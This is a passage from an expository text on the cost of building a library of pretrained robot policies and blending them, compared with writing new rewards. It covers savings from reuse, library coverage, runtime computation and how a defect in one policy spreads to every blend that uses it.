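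Reuse across users may be the largest saving. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that engineers can write a task's basic reward once and reuse it, but the work of specifying how the agent should behave grows in proportion to the number of different behaviours people want. A library of pretrained policies spreads part of that work across requests. Suppose that training three policies takes 30 hours each, finding a blend takes 2.5 hours, and designing and training on a new reward takes 30 hours. The library takes 90 hours to build and saves 27.5 hours on each request, so it yields a net saving from the fourth request onward.

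That assumes the library can satisfy every request. If it fails, the engineer has spent 2.5 hours on the search and still needs the new reward:

| Share of requests the library can satisfy | Average hours per request | Requests needed to repay the library |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 | 4 |
| Half | 17.5 | 8 |
| One in ten | 29.5 | 180 |

These figures are illustrative and leave out the time people spend judging, but they show that coverage matters more than search speed. Even if the search took no time, a library that satisfied one request in ten would need 30 requests to save as much time as it took to build.

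### What composition costs

The 90-hour figure in the example also doesn't show how much specification work was needed. Each library policy needs a reward, demonstrations or some other description of what it should do, and any of the errors that Booth and colleagues describe can occur at this stage. Puppeteer's controller took about 12 days to train, after other researchers had recorded the motions and written the reward for copying them. Spread over eight tasks, that is about a day and a half each, but it would be a lot of training for a single task.

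The clearest advantage of reward engineering is that it can produce behaviours that nobody has yet produced, as the package task shows. Suppose a library contained the policy that threw the package and the one that leaned on it. Both deliver the package, and a search could find the best mixture of the two, but no mixture is likely to make the humanoid place both hands on the package and push. RDA produced that behaviour by making the reward for moving the package depend on contact from both hands, then training again.

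A library of pretrained policies can sometimes avoid conflicts between rewards. In a basketball task, RDA's reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from exploring how to throw it, and Lee and colleagues list such conflicts as a limitation of their method. A program could switch between a policy trained to catch and another trained to throw without adding their rewards together. The throwing policy would have to work from the position the catching policy left the body in, which is the kind of problem MaestroMotif avoided by training its skills together.

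Blends can also take more computation to run. A policy trained on a new reward is one network, whereas a blend of three separate policies has to run all three before each action. When Sadikoglu and colleagues ran their trot on a real robot dog, the policy chose the robot's movements 50 times a second, which left at most 20 milliseconds for each decision. Running three networks in that time might be easy if they are small but not if they are large. Averaging the policies' parameters into one network avoids the problem if the policies share a starting point. Otherwise, an engineer could train a single network to imitate the blend, but that would require the kind of training run that composition was supposed to save.

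Reuse spreads defects as well as savings. If the careful policy mishandles crystal, every owner whose blend relies on it may lose a glass, even if their own search criterion was perfect. A faulty reward written for one owner would have harmed only that owner. The defect may also be hard to find, because a library policy can pass every test in ordinary kitchens, just as the participants' rewards worked when the food was close to the water. To repair it, the maker has to retrain the policy and should also retest every blend that uses it, because each owner chose weights that suited the old version.
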